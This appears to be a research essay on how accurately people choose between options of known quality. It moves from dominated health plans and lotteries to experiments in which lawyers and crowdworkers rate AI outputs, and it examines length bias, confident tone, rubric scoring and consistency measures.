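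The employer's printed guide made the plans harder to compare than necessary. It listed premiums and deductibles on different pages. From the second year on, a yellow arrow labeled "Most members are in this plan" pointed at one of the dominated plans. In the fourth year, the guide omitted the employer's contribution to the savings account, so employees had to find that figure elsewhere before they could tell which plan was cheaper. An online questionnaire also included warnings about the paperwork and about having to pay large bills before the savings account had filled up.

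Brooks and Hamman establish only that one plan dominates another financially. The dominant plan may still be worse in other respects that an employee cares about. For example, an employee with no savings may be unable to pay a large bill in January, even if the high-deductible plan is cheaper over the whole year.

### Display, knowledge or preference

People may choose these dominated options because the display hides the relevant comparison, because they lack the knowledge to make it, or because they understand what they would lose and prefer the option anyway.

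Someone who struggles to save might reasonably prefer a dominated health plan. In the worked example, they might willingly pay an extra $44 a month in premiums, and more in total, to avoid an extra $250 in medical bills that can arrive all at once. Someone with this preference should still choose the plan after learning how much more it costs, and Bhargava and colleagues tested whether people do.

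They ran two experiments in which people made hypothetical choices between plans. In the first, simpler menus helped only a little, so the employees' errors can't have come mainly from having too many plans to look through. In the second, the researchers explained the financial consequences of each choice, and the share of people choosing a dominated plan fell from 48% to 18%. In the example above, a note that the lower deductible costs at least $278 more in any year would similarly spare the reader the arithmetic. If most people had already known the extra cost and accepted it, the explanation would have changed little. The remaining 18% may include some people with an informed preference, but it also includes anyone who slipped or misread the explanation.

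Knowledge of insurance also matters. In the experiments, under 2% of the subjects with a high understanding of insurance chose a dominated plan. Brooks and Hamman found a weaker relationship among real employees. Of the 10% of surveyed employees who answered every question about insurance correctly, 35% still enrolled in a dominated plan, compared with about 80% of all employees. One possible reason for the difference between the studies is that the experimental subjects had the relevant figures in front of them, while the employees had to find one of the most important figures themselves. Employees also had to live with their choice, so worries about cash and paperwork may have counted for more. The researchers did not assign knowledge at random in either case, and people who know a lot about insurance may also be more careful in general.

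The evidence that display matters is the strongest, because experimenters assigned the displays at random. Splitting the lottery tickets cut dominated choices from 68% to 18%, and spelling out the consequences of the health plans cut them from 48% to 18%. Pie charts and shorter menus helped much less. The successful displays removed the need for a step that people were failing to do themselves, either matching up groups of tickets or comparing a premium with a possible saving. People who know how to do that step can manage with a poor display, which may be why education and insurance knowledge also reduce errors.

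### Reading AI outputs

None of these experiments used AI outputs, so the error rates don't carry over. Birnbaum designed the lotteries to make the worse one look better, and a typical pair of chatbot answers will be less misleading. Raters also judge many pairs, sometimes with detailed instructions, whereas most people in the training experiments saw only a few lotteries.

What does carry over is that people who miss a flaw may do worse than guess. The earlier accuracy formula assumed that they guess, and a more general version replaces its 50% with a rate $g$:

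$$\text{accuracy} = d \times c + (1-d) \times g$$

$g$ is the chance that a rater who misses the flaw still chooses correctly. In the compact lotteries, $g$ was 32% if nobody detected the dominance, and lower if some people did. If $g$ were 32% rather than 50%, the rater who detects 40% of flaws would be right on 58% of pairs instead of 68%. The same could happen with AI outputs whenever a surface cue, such as a confident tone, favours the worse output. When the cue favours the better output, as length did in Yang and colleagues' legal pairs, $g$ rises above 50%.

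Raters who make this kind of error may not report any doubt. People who chose the worse lottery rarely said they were indifferent, even when they could. A "tie" button would therefore do little to help a misled rater, though it can still help one who sees no difference.

A rough equivalent of the split form for AI outputs is to line up two versions of a text or program so that only their differences stand out. Someone choosing between lotteries can see at once that £96 is better than £90, but a rater shown the lines where the two averaging functions differ may still have to run both functions to find out which is better.

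## Why some comparisons are harder than others

The logit choice model predicts accuracy only from the value gap between two options. The gap between $5.00 and $4.99 is tiny, so the model predicts almost as many wrong choices as right ones, though hardly anyone would take the smaller sum. In half of the comparisons that Tervonen and colleagues made, respondents likewise failed dominance tests less often than the model predicted. The model predicts the same accuracy for a small advantage that anyone can see as for an equally small one that takes work to establish.

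### Dividing the gap by the total difference

Shubatt and Yang (2024), in *Tradeoffs and Comparison Complexity*, propose that the difficulty comes from tradeoffs. Two options are easy to compare when nearly all their differences favour the same one, and hard when the chooser has to set large advantages against large disadvantages. Their measure is the ratio of the value gap to the sum of the attribute-by-attribute differences, with every difference counted as positive:

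$$r = \frac{|v_A - v_B|}{\sum_k |\beta_k (A_k - B_k)|}$$

$A_k$ and $B_k$ are the two options' levels on attribute $k$, $\beta_k$ is that attribute's weight, and an option's value $v$ is the weighted sum of its levels. When both weights are 1, these two pairs have the same gap but different ratios.

| Pair | First attribute | Second attribute | Value gap | Total difference | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
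| (8, 5) against (6, 4) | +2 | +1 | 3 | 3 | 1 |
| (10, 2) against (5, 4) | +5 | −2 | 3 | 7 | 3/7 |

The logit model predicts the same accuracy for both pairs, 95% if the values are on the model's scale. In the ratio model, the first pair is easier. Its better option leads on both attributes, so the gap equals the total difference and the ratio is 1, the maximum. In the second pair, the chooser has to weigh a lead of 5 against a deficit of 2. Every pair with a dominated option has a ratio of 1, however small the gap.

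To turn the ratio into a probability of choosing the better option, Shubatt and Yang use

$$G(r) = (1-\kappa) - (0.5-\kappa)(1-r)^{\gamma}$$

where $\kappa$ is the error rate that remains even under dominance and $\gamma$ controls how quickly accuracy rises with the ratio. A ratio of 0 gives 50%. With the values they fitted to choices between phone plans, $\kappa = 0.09$ and $\gamma = 2.36$, predicted accuracy is 91% for the first pair and 80% for the second. A version with a third parameter gives 96% and 80%.

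They also prove that, when there are at least three attributes and all of them matter, choice probabilities depend on the ratio in this way exactly when they satisfy five axioms:

- Continuity: small changes to the options produce small changes in the probabilities, as long as the options differ.
- Linearity: mixing both options with the same third option, in the same proportions, changes nothing.
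- Moderate transitivity: if most people choose A over B and B over C, the majority for A over C is larger than the smaller of those two majorities, unless all three are equal.
- Dominance: people choose most accurately when one option dominates the other, and equally accurately in all such pairs.
- Simplification: merging the differences on two attributes into one, with the values unchanged, never makes a comparison harder.

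The options (10, 7, 9) and (3, 15, 5) have total values of 26 and 23, a gap of 3. Their attributes differ by a total of 19, so the ratio of the gap to the total difference is about 0.16. Replacing the first option with (3, 14, 9) keeps its value at 26 but makes the first attribute the same in both options. The total difference falls to 5 and the ratio rises to 0.6. This comparison is simpler because some of the chooser's adding and subtracting has already been done.

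### Phone plans with a right answer

To observe errors directly, Shubatt and Yang told 493 people how much data an imaginary customer used each month and asked them to choose phone plans for that customer. The plans had two to four attributes, such as a monthly fee, a price per gigabyte and the cost of the device. Participants could earn a bonus that depended on how much money they saved the customer, so each of the 662 pairs of plans had a correct answer regardless of the participant's own preferences.

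A linear fit to the results gives an error rate of about 6% when the ratio is 1 and 32% as it approaches 0. Participants answered ten questions twice. They contradicted themselves about 5% of the time when one option nearly dominated the other, and more than four times as often at the lowest ratios. Low ratios also made people slower and less sure of their answers.

These relationships stayed the same after Shubatt and Yang adjusted for the value gap, but they had deliberately kept that gap within a narrow range. In the pairs with two attributes, for instance, the intended gap was always $3.84 or $5.76. The experiment is therefore good evidence that tradeoffs matter when the gap is roughly constant, but poor evidence on how much the gap itself matters.

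The narrow range also makes the logit model look worse than it is. It explains 0.1% of the variation in how often people chose each phone plan, but a model that uses only the gap can't explain much when the gap barely varies. Shubatt and Yang's other two data sets allow a fairer comparison. In one, 829 people chose between sums of money paid at different dates. The other contains nearly 10,000 pairs of lotteries from earlier experiments.

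| Choices between | Standard logit model | Best rival model | Ratio model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phone plans | 0.1% | 34% | 36% |
| Delayed payments | 76% | 79% | 89% |
| Lotteries | 54% | 59% | 72% |

Each percentage is the share of the variation in choice rates that a model explains. The rival models keep the logit formula but change the assumptions about how people value the options, for example by adding a tendency to overweight small probabilities. The ratio model instead changes the assumptions about how hard people find the comparison. It explains clearly more of the variation for payments and lotteries, and about as much for phone plans.

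### Is dominance always the easiest case?

The dominance axiom implies that people never agree more on a pair with a tradeoff than on a pair with a dominated option. Shubatt and Yang tested this by comparing every dominance problem in their data with every tradeoff problem. They counted a violation whenever the share of people choosing the dominating option was smaller than the share choosing the more popular option in the tradeoff problem.

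| Choices between | Dominance problems | Tradeoff problems | Comparisons that violate the axiom | Dominance problems with any statistically significant violation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phone plans | 38 | 624 | 15.62% | None |
| Delayed payments | 51 | 1,046 | 13.95% | None |
| Lotteries | 1,780 | 9,140 | 7.66% | 10% |

The violation percentages are easy to misread as rates of choosing a dominated option. If 95% of people choose the dominating plan in one problem and 97% choose the cheaper plan in a tradeoff problem, that counts as a violation, although only 5% chose a dominated plan. Many of these violations are probably due to chance. The phone and payment problems had about 37 answers each, so one person's choice moves a rate by nearly 3 percentage points.

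The actual error rates come from a smaller test that Shubatt and Yang used to decide how to measure the total difference. A rival approach uses straight-line distance instead of adding up the sizes of the differences. For example, the gap is 4 both when (4, 0, 0) is compared with (0, 0, 0) and when (−1, 2, 3) is compared with (0, 0, 0). Adding up gives total differences of 4 and 6, so the first pair, which has a dominated option, is easier. Straight-line distance gives 4 and 3.7, which would make the second pair easier even though it involves a tradeoff.

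The two approaches fit the phone data about equally well overall, but they differ on 25 of the problems. People made errors on 4.53% of choices in the 12 that had a dominated option and 12.28% in the 13 that had a tradeoff. This supports the approach that adds up the differences. The 4.53% is also the rate at which people chose strictly dominated options, and it is close to the median of about 4% in the health surveys, which also listed every attribute.

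Lotteries fit the axiom less well. The axiom requires accuracy to be the same in all lottery dominance problems, but it differed significantly from the average in 18.65% of them. The model fails badly on the compact form of the twenty-ticket lotteries described earlier. The ratio is 1 in both the compact and the split form, because it depends on the prizes and their chances and not on the display. With the settings that Shubatt and Yang fitted to lottery choices, the model therefore predicts 85% accuracy in both forms. Observed accuracy was 82% in the split form and 32% in the compact form. Shubatt and Yang acknowledge that their model ignores differences in how transparent dominance is, so although it can explain why tradeoffs are hard, it can't explain why people miss hidden dominance.

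The phone data also weakly suggest that people count advantages. Only one of 99 tests of simplification showed a statistically significant violation, but accuracy tended to fall when two advantages of the better plan became one large advantage, and to rise when two of its disadvantages became one. If raters of AI outputs count in the same way, which was not tested here, they will tend to favor an answer with several small merits over an answer with one big merit.

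### When differences in taste look like difficulty

Most experiments pool many people's answers, and Si (2026), in *Is Complexity the Problem?*, argues that differences between those people can look exactly like difficult comparisons. In John Clithero's experiment on snack foods, people chose KitKat over M&M's 84% of the time, M&M's over Fruit Snacks 58% of the time, and KitKat over Fruit Snacks 61% of the time. If everyone shared one scale of value, KitKat would be further above Fruit Snacks than above M&M's, so it should have beaten Fruit Snacks at least 84% of the time. The lower figure need not mean that a chocolate bar is hard to compare with a fruit snack. Si shows that the following population, in which nobody ever hesitates or makes a mistake, produces the same figures.

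| Share of people | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 58% | KitKat | M&M's | Fruit Snacks |
| 23% | Fruit Snacks | KitKat | M&M's |
| 16% | Fruit Snacks | M&M's | KitKat |
| 3% | KitKat | Fruit Snacks | M&M's |

Differences in taste can't produce every pattern of choices. If 90% of people prefer A to B and 90% prefer B to C, at most 20% can disagree with at least one of those rankings, so at least 80% must prefer A to C. If only 60% chose A over C, something other than taste would have to be involved. The ratio model couldn't explain that pattern either, because moderate transitivity would require at least 90% to choose A over C. Si found that with five options or fewer, a mixture of tastes can reproduce every pattern that this kind of difficulty can produce, so pooled choices among so few options can't show that the difficulty exists. In Clithero's data and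 in an experiment on image similarity, Si also found that differences between people explained the choices better than difficulty did.

This objection applies much less to the phone plan experiment, which had correct answers and paid people according to how much they saved. People may still have used different shortcuts. If some looked only at the monthly fee and others only at the price of data, they would mostly agree when one plan dominated and split when there was a tradeoff. Errors would then rise as the ratio fell, even if nobody found the comparison harder. Shortcuts may explain some of the errors, but they don't explain why participants contradicted themselves much more often at low ratios, because someone who follows a fixed shortcut gives the same answer when the question comes up again.

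The objection is stronger for the lottery and payment data, where the right choice depends on a person's tastes. Low ratios again made people's answers to repeated questions less consistent, which suggests that some of the difficulty is real. But the models in the fit comparison assume that everyone has the same preferences, so some of the ratio model's better fit could come from differences in taste rather than difficulty.

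The same ambiguity arises with AI outputs that are meant to be worse but are not strictly dominated. Asking the same raters to judge the pair again would help separate difficulty from taste.

### Finding the flaw before weighing it

Theories of difficult choices often assume that people know what each option offers. In *Subjective Complexity Under Uncertainty*, Valenzuela-Stookey (2020) measures a gamble's complexity by the number of distinct outcomes it can have. Each person can put a definite value on gambles with up to a certain number of outcomes, but may be unable to do so for gambles with more. The theory assumes that people always recognise when one gamble is at least as good as another whatever happens. It also assumes that they understand what every gamble would deliver in every circumstance, so their only difficulty is comparing the gambles.

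A rater comparing the two averaging functions from the first section doesn't have that knowledge. One function dominates the other, so the ratio is 1 and the comparison should be as easy as possible. But the flaw affects the choice only after the rater finds it.

The earlier accuracy formula, $d \times c + (1-d) \times g$, separates the two steps.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that 40% of raters find the flaw ($d$), 95% of those choose correctly ($c$), and 45% of the rest choose correctly ($g$). Here $g$ is below 50% because the flawed output sounds slightly more confident. Accuracy is then 0.38 + 0.27, or 65%. The table changes one number at a time.

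| Illustration | Find the flaw | Correct after finding it | Correct without finding it | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 40% | 95% | 45% | 65% |
| More raters find the flaw | 60% | 95% | 45% | 75% |
| Fewer raters find the flaw | 10% | 95% | 45% | 50% |
| Everyone who finds it chooses correctly | 40% | 100% | 45% | 67% |
| The weighing is harder | 40% | 80% | 45% | 59% |
| The misleading cue is stronger | 40% | 95% | 30% | 56% |
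| The cue favours the better output | 40% | 95% | 70% | 80% |

Each additional 10 percentage points of raters who find the flaw raises overall accuracy by 5 points, because finding it raises a rater's accuracy from 45% to 95%. The 80% in the row for harder weighing is the accuracy the phone plan model predicts at a ratio of 3/7. Even a tradeoff of that size lowers overall accuracy by only 6 points here, because it affects only the raters who found the flaw.

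Accuracy alone isn't enough to identify which step went wrong. Raters who never find a flaw can also reach 65% by following a cue that tends to favor the better option, but their accuracy would fall sharply on pairs where the cue favors the dominated one.

### Sensitivity and suspicion

Psychologists use signal detection theory to describe how people pick out a faint signal from noise. It separates sensitivity, which is how well someone can distinguish signal from noise, from the person's readiness to report a signal. Shubatt and Yang's model works in a similar way. The chooser receives an impression that equals +1 if A is better and −1 if B is better, plus random noise. The noise has variance $1/\tau$, where $\tau$ rises with the ratio, and accuracy is

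$$\Phi(\sqrt{\tau})$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. In signal detection theory, the accuracy of an unbiased pairwise comparison is $\Phi(d'/\sqrt{2})$, where $d'$ ("d-prime") is the standard measure of sensitivity and has nothing to do with the detection rate $d$ above. The two formulas agree when $d' = \sqrt{2\tau}$.

An accuracy of 65% corresponds to a $d'$ of about 0.5, but no rater in the opening example has that sensitivity. Raters who found the flaw perform as if their $d'$ were 2.3. Those who missed it are right less than half the time, so they show a bias toward the worse output as well as low sensitivity.

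Signal detection theory also accounts for false alarms, which the simple accuracy formula leaves out. Suppose a rater flags an error in 40% of flawed outputs and 10% of sound ones, and that a flag on one output doesn't affect the chance of a flag on the other. Only the flawed output is flagged in 36% of pairs, and only the sound one in 6%. In both cases the rater prefers the unflagged output. If the rater chooses correctly 45% of the time in the remaining 58% of pairs, those pairs add 26 percentage points to the 36, for an overall accuracy of 62%.

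If the rater becomes more suspicious and flags 60% of flawed outputs but also 30% of sound ones, accuracy rises only to 63%, because false alarms cancel almost all the benefit of finding more flaws. A test that counts only the flaws found would show a large improvement.

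## Rater accuracy on pairs of AI outputs with a known quality order

People compare AI outputs much more accurately when one of them obviously fails. Almost everyone gives a lower rating to an output that answers the wrong request. But when practising lawyers compare two competent legal memos, and the experimenter has merely asked for one to be better, they choose that one about two-thirds of the time.

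### Pairs in which one output plainly fails

In *Human Feedback Is Not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) paid crowdworkers to rate AI outputs such as news summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides. As an attention check, they sometimes replaced one output in a pair with the same model's answer to a different request. Raters gave the mismatched answer the lower score over 97% of the time. These pairs come close to strict dominance because an answer to a different request is useless to the person asking. Raters needed no specialist knowledge to spot the worse output, since they could simply compare it with the request.

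Specialists also do well when one output follows an instruction and the other doesn't. *Evaluating Large Language Models at Evaluating Instruction Following* (2023) introduced LLMBar, a collection of such pairs. In its adversarial part, the output that fails the instruction looks better on the surface. Two of the paper's authors who had not helped curate the pairs both judged the same sample of 80. They agreed on 94% of the sample overall and on 95% of the adversarial pairs.

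That figure measures agreement, so it shows only that the two researchers' average accuracy was at most 97%. Their accuracy was probably still high, because they knew about the traps and are unlikely to have fallen for the same ones repeatedly. Ordinary raters, who wouldn't know about the traps, would probably do worse. The output that breaks the instruction also isn't strictly dominated, since it may be better written.

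Some of LLMBar's labels are debatable too. *The Comparative Trap* (Jeong, Park and colleagues, 2024) reproduces a pair whose instruction asks for a witty headline summarising a study that found spinach can increase intelligence. The output labelled better is "Spinach: The New Brain Food, or Just Another Leafy Green?" The other is "Spinach It To Win: Eating Spinach Can Boost Your Brain Power!" Many readers would say the second headline has the better pun and states the finding more clearly, but a rater who chose it would be marked wrong.

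### Lawyers comparing legal work

Yang and colleagues tested more experienced raters on longer outputs. They recruited 51 practising lawyers, with a median of 10 years' experience, and gave them 30 tasks from the legal AI company Harvey. In one task, the AI had to rewrite an indemnification clause in the client's favour. In another, it had to chart every harm a witness described in a deposition.

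Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the outputs at three quality levels. Its prompt listed six qualities, including precision, completeness and nuance, and asked for all six at the same level, either "excellent", "good" or "intermediate". The researchers generated 50 versions at each level for every task, so two lawyers rarely judged exactly the same pair.

In 1,530 comparisons, the lawyers chose the output from the higher level 66.9% of the time (95% confidence interval 62.2% to 71.5%). They couldn't declare a tie, and the instructions told them to go with a slight preference even if the choice felt like a coin toss. A rater who recognised the better output in 34% of pairs and guessed on the rest would get the same score.

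The median comparison took 1.92 minutes, which is too short to check a memo against the source documents of more than 100 pages that came with some tasks. The instructions allowed up to 20 minutes but encouraged skimming. Slower work was somewhat more accurate than faster work (70.8% against 64.9%), but the researchers didn't assign the time, so more careful lawyers may simply have taken longer.

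Lawyers with 20 or more years of practice chose the intended output least often, about 56% of the time, compared with about 74% for those with up to seven years. The most experienced group had only seven members, so the difference may not hold up in a larger sample. If the difference is real, senior lawyers may read less carefully, or they may have different standards and prefer a shorter memo that reaches the point sooner.

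The second explanation is possible because the quality levels do not create strict dominance. An "intermediate" memo may be easier to use than an "excellent" one, or may contain fewer mistakes. When Yang and colleagues used GPT-5.4 to check the levels, it chose "excellent" over "good" only 69% of the time, and "good" over "intermediate" 67% of the time. Some other methods of producing the outputs, such as using models of different sizes, gave rates of up to 90%, but the researchers rejected them because they didn't want the comparisons to be too easy.

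Some of the lawyers' supposed errors may therefore be correct judgments. Suppose the intended order is wrong for 15% of pairs. A rater who picks the truly better output with probability $a$, whichever way the pair is labelled, would match the intended order with probability

$$0.85a + 0.15(1-a)$$

$a$ must be 74% for this to equal 66.9%. The 15% is hypothetical, but any mislabelling of this kind would make the lawyers look less accurate than they were.

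None of these studies tests strict dominance in long outputs, and a limited search found no other study that does. Researchers could test it directly by copying a long memo, changing one filing deadline to a wrong date, and asking lawyers to choose between the two versions. Experiments with errors planted in code come closer to this design.

### How 66.9% becomes a correlation of 0.908

Yang and colleagues also report a stronger result for the same comparisons. They pooled the lawyers' choices within each task, used the Bradley–Terry model to rank the three levels, and compared that ranking with the intended one. Spearman's rank correlation between the two, which is 1 for identical rankings and −1 for reversed ones, averaged 0.908 across the 30 tasks.

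With three levels, swapping two adjacent ones lowers a task's correlation from 1 to 0.5. If 24 tasks came out in the intended order and six had one such swap, the average correlation would be 0.90. The ranking does not reflect margins, so a level that narrowly beats another counts as much as one that wins every time.

| Levels compared | Tasks in the intended order after pooling comparisons | Tasks in the intended order after pooling rubric scores |
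|---|---|---|
| Good and intermediate | 93% | 60% |
| Excellent and good | 83% | 53% |
| Excellent and intermediate | 97% | 57% |

The 97% means that the lawyers' pooled choices put the excellent and intermediate memos in the intended order in 29 of 30 tasks, not that individual lawyers were right 97% of the time. Preference rates for individual judgments by quality level are available for 300 pairs that the researchers later used in a test of length. In those pairs, lawyers originally preferred "excellent" to "intermediate" 74% of the time and "excellent" to "good", a smaller difference in quality, 64% of the time.

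Pooling judgments raises these rates because individual errors partly cancel out. Each pair of levels in each task received 17 judgments on average. If every judgment independently has a 66.9% chance of being right, the majority of 17 judgments will be right 93% of the time, close to the 91% average in the table's middle column.

The calculation assumes that lawyers don't tend to make the same mistakes. Their agreement with each other offers a rough check. Two independent judgments that are each right 66.9% of the time should agree in

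$$0.669^2 + 0.331^2 = 0.557$$

or 55.7% of cases. The observed figure was 55.3%. If lawyers had consistently misjudged particular comparisons, they would have agreed more often. However, they saw different versions of the outputs, so the check can't detect a misleading memo that would have fooled all of them. Pooling also can't remove a bias that most raters share.

### Comparing outputs or scoring them separately

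For other tasks, the same lawyers scored each output separately against a rubric of criteria that legal experts had written for that task. When Yang and colleagues compared the scores, the output from the higher level scored higher 54.2% of the time, counting ties as half. The pooled rank correlation was 0.150. Scoring one output took a median of 4.73 minutes, longer than comparing two.

The main reason is that outputs from different levels usually met the same criteria. When the researchers compared "excellent" and "good" outputs on one criterion at a time, 76% of the comparisons were ties. The excellent output got more points in 13% and fewer in 11%.

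This may mean that the rubrics were too crude, because a criterion based on whether a memo mentions a clause doesn't measure how well the memo explains it. But it may also mean that the "excellent" outputs weren't much better. The experts wrote the rubrics to describe what a good answer contains, and 80% of the 84 criteria that the researchers examined concerned one of the six qualities that the prompts varied. If an excellent memo hardly scores better on them, its advantage may lie mostly in elaboration that the lawyers like but the client doesn't need. The experiment can't show which explanation is right, because it has no measure of quality apart from the labels in the prompts.

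AI judges can be less accurate when they compare two outputs side by side than when they score each one separately. Jeong and colleagues tested several models with both methods. On ordinary chatbot answers, GPT-4o-mini matched the human choice 67% of the time when comparing and 62% when scoring separately. On LLMBar's adversarial pairs, separate scoring did better, with 78% against 68% for comparison.

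The researchers then read the explanations behind 100 wrong choices in side-by-side comparisons. In 64 of them, the AI judge correctly described what was wrong with the worse output but still chose it. In the earlier accuracy formula, such errors lower $c$, the chance of choosing correctly after finding the flaw, but don't affect the detection rate $d$. Jeong and colleagues suggest that direct comparison makes judges more likely to be swayed by superficial advantages. They didn't test people, so their results don't show whether the format affects human raters the same way.

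The two studies are compatible. Length, the most visible surface cue in the legal pairs, nearly always favoured the output that the researchers intended to be better, whereas surface cues in the adversarial pairs favoured the worse one. A method that makes raters more sensitive to such cues will therefore score well on the legal pairs and poorly on the adversarial pairs.

The same problem affects the AI judges in Yang and colleagues' study. All eight recovered the intended order better when comparing memos than when scoring them with a rubric. Claude Opus 4.8 chose the higher level 89% of the time, compared with 66.9% for the lawyers, but a judge that always chose the longer memo would have scored even higher. Claude may have distinguished the memos' quality better than the lawyers did, or it may just have favored longer memos more strongly.

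### A test that reversed the lengths

The typical "excellent" memo was about twice as long as the "intermediate" one for the same task. To find out how much length mattered, Yang and colleagues brought back 12 of the lawyers and showed them 300 pairs they had judged before. The excellent memo in each pair stayed the same, but Claude wrote a new version of the intermediate one that was meant to be longer than the excellent memo by as much as the original had been shorter. For example, if the excellent memo had 1,500 words and the intermediate one had 800, the target for the new version was 2,200.

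| Levels compared | Judgments | Chose "excellent" when it was longer | Chose "excellent" when it was shorter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Excellent and intermediate | 180 | 74.4% | 42.8% |
| Excellent and good | 120 | 64.2% | 45.0% |
| All | 300 | 70.3% | 43.7% |

Yang and colleagues estimate the role of length with a simple model. It assumes that being longer helps the excellent memo by $L$ percentage points, that being shorter hurts it by the same amount, and that all its other merits add $Q$ points in both cases:

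$$50 + Q + L = 70.3 \qquad 50 + Q - L = 43.7$$

Subtracting one equation from the other gives $L = 13.3$, which leaves $Q = 7.0$. $L$ therefore makes up about 66% of the original 20.3-point advantage over chance. For memos of equal length, the model predicts that lawyers would choose the excellent one 57% of the time. These estimates are imprecise because few lawyers took part. The confidence interval for the share associated with length runs from about 44% to 94%.

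Lawyers seem to have responded to which memo was longer rather than to how much longer it was. In the original comparisons, they chose the higher level 64% of the time when the memos differed least in length (at most 337 words) and 66% when they differed most (at least 962 words). This would fit a quick rule of treating the longer memo as more thorough.

These results don't establish that 66% of the lawyers' advantage over chance was bias. A longer memo may cover an exception that the shorter one omits, and a lawyer who prefers it for that reason is judging well. The new versions of the weaker memos also had room for analysis that the originals lacked. Nobody checked independently that they were still worse, so the 56.3% of choices that went to them weren't necessarily errors. To isolate length bias, the researchers would have to add words that contribute nothing, so that the longer memo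 is clearly no better.

An older experiment, *Style Over Substance* (2023), gives more direct evidence of bias, though mostly in an AI judge. It used constructed answers, some with planted factual errors and some cut short. Crowdworkers, experts and GPT-4 all tended to favour longer answers, experts least and GPT-4 most. Based on GPT-4's choices alone, answers with several minor factual errors had an Elo rating of 1206, compared with 1096 for short correct answers. A lead of 110 points corresponds to winning about 65% of comparisons. The short correct answers don't strictly dominate the longer ones, however, because a long answer with minor errors may include useful information that a short correct one leaves out.

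### Confident tone and factual errors

Raters can see at a glance which output is longer, but they may need to look up several claims to tell which is more accurate. Hosking and colleagues suspected that raters would give too little weight to qualities that take effort to check. They asked one group of crowdworkers to give 900 outputs an overall score from 1 to 5 and another group to mark which of ten types of error each output contained. They estimated how much each type of error lowered the overall score.

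Refusing a reasonable request lowered the score most. Factual errors and misstatements of the request's contents lowered it much less. Raters may have noticed the factual errors but not cared much, or may have missed them. The regression can't separate these explanations, and the people marking the errors could miss them too.

A follow-up experiment suggests that raters miss factual errors, especially in confident writing. Hosking and colleagues gave the models hidden instructions to write either "authoritatively, assertively and persuasively" or cautiously and with uncertainty. Crowdworkers again marked the errors, and the researchers carefully checked 300 examples for each error type. The crowdworkers found fewer factual errors than the researchers did, and the gap was larger for the assertive outputs than for the cautious ones.

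The crowdworkers even reversed the order for the cautious outputs, marking more factual errors in them than in outputs written without any instruction about tone. The researchers found fewer errors in the cautious outputs, which tended to be shorter and made fewer claims that could be wrong.

This is good evidence that tone affects how people judge facts, but it doesn't give an accuracy rate for choosing between outputs, because the raters marked errors in each output. The outputs also differed in content as well as tone, and the researchers acknowledge that they weren't impartial judges of their own hypothesis. In the same experiment, outputs that sounded more assertive tended to receive higher overall scores, with a correlation of 0.68. That could be because confidence impresses raters, because better outputs sound more confident, or both.

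Raters' overall impression of an output can also affect how they judge specific errors. When Hosking and colleagues paired an answer with the wrong request, crowdworkers were more likely to say that it contained factual errors, despite being told to judge facts regardless of the request. Separate accuracy ratings may therefore still reflect the rater's general opinion of the output.

More recent findings on tone are mixed. *Faithful or Fabricated?* (2026) cites research in which AI judges penalised expressions of uncertainty but people did not. This may differ from the earlier result because of how uncertain the outputs were. Hosking and colleagues told their models to write as if unfamiliar with the topic, and one output began with a disclaimer about not knowing much about making sloe gin. A competent answer that uses "probably" where appropriate may not put people off in the same way.

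References can also make an output look more reliable than it is. In *Plausibility as Failure* (2025), evaluators judged AI answers over three rounds and tended to treat dense text and many references as signs of quality, whether or not the references were credible or relevant. They missed some factual errors amid the detail. The study describes what evaluators valued but does not measure how often they chose wrongly.

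A misleading tone or a long list of references could reduce $g$, the chance that a rater who misses the flaw still chooses correctly, to below 50%. None of the studies above measured $g$ directly.

### Consistency when the right answer is unknown

Researchers can test whether raters' judgments are consistent even when nobody knows which output is better. Feng, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?*, developed such a test, called SAGE. They designed it for AI judges but also gave 50 of its questions to 20 graduate-level raters.

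Each question had six answers, making 15 pairs. In the easy version, the answers came from six models of very different ability. In the hard version, all six came from Gemini 2.5 Flash, so they were closer in quality. Raters judged each pair twice, with the answers in reverse order the second time, for a total of 30 judgments per question.

SAGE uses two measures of inconsistency:

- Intra-pair instability is the share of pairs for which the two judgments conflict. If one judgment favours answer A and the other favours answer B or calls a tie, the pair counts as unstable.
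- Weak total order violation is the smallest number of the 30 judgments that would have to change before all of them fitted a single ranking, with ties allowed.

| | Easy version | Hard version |
|---|---|---|
| Intra-pair instability | 14.5% | 33.2% |
| Judgments that would have to change, out of 30 | 2.2 | 6.5 |
| Average time per comparison | 7.3 minutes | 10.4 minutes |

For human raters, intra-pair instability mostly measures disagreement between raters. Feng and colleagues gave the two orders of each pair to different raters so nobody could repeat an answer from memory. A conflict may mean that the position of the answers influenced someone, or equally that the two raters had different opinions. The figures therefore don't show that an individual rater would reverse a third of their own judgments on the hard pairs.

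The second measure also captures circular preferences, such as A over B, B over C and C over A. Every unstable pair requires at least one judgment to change. Unstable pairs account for nearly all of the 2.2 changes on the easy version and about 5.0 of the 6.5 on the hard version. The other 1.5 come from judgments that conflict across different pairs. Because the judgments came from several people, any one rater may not have had circular preferences.

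Feng and colleagues point out that the second measure gives a minimum error rate. If there is one correct ranking, the number of wrong judgments must be at least the smallest number that would have to change to make the judgments consistent. For the hard version, that minimum is 6.5 out of 30, so accuracy can be at most 78%. For the easy version, it can be at most 93%.

These limits apply only if a correct ranking exists. Otherwise, some of the disagreement is a matter of taste. The correct order would be known if one output strictly dominated the other, but SAGE includes no pairs built that way. Its easy pairs match an answer from a stronger model with one from a weaker model, and the weaker model's answer is sometimes better.

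The raters in SAGE spent several times as long on each comparison as the typical lawyer in Yang and colleagues' study, and still disagreed with each other on a third of the hard pairs. More time would probably help the lawyers, but SAGE gives little reason to expect it to make their judgments consistent. Accuracy could also be well below the 78% limit, because raters can agree on the wrong answer.

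## How complexity and ease of checking change accuracy on AI outputs

Extra time helps raters only if they can do something useful with it. Whether they can depends on what makes the output hard to judge, and people call outputs "complex" for at least four reasons. Each row of this table describes an invented program with one wrong line.

| Source of difficulty | Example | What the rater is short of |
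|---|---|---|
| Length | The wrong line sits somewhere in 2,000 lines of simple code | Time to read it all |
| Number of steps | The program does 30 calculations, each using the previous result | Ability to follow the whole chain |
| Knowledge required | The program estimates a population's variance from a sample but divides by the count, when it should divide by one less | Statistics |
| Cost of a conclusive check | The program is a short climate simulation that takes a week to run | A quick way to see whether the result is right |

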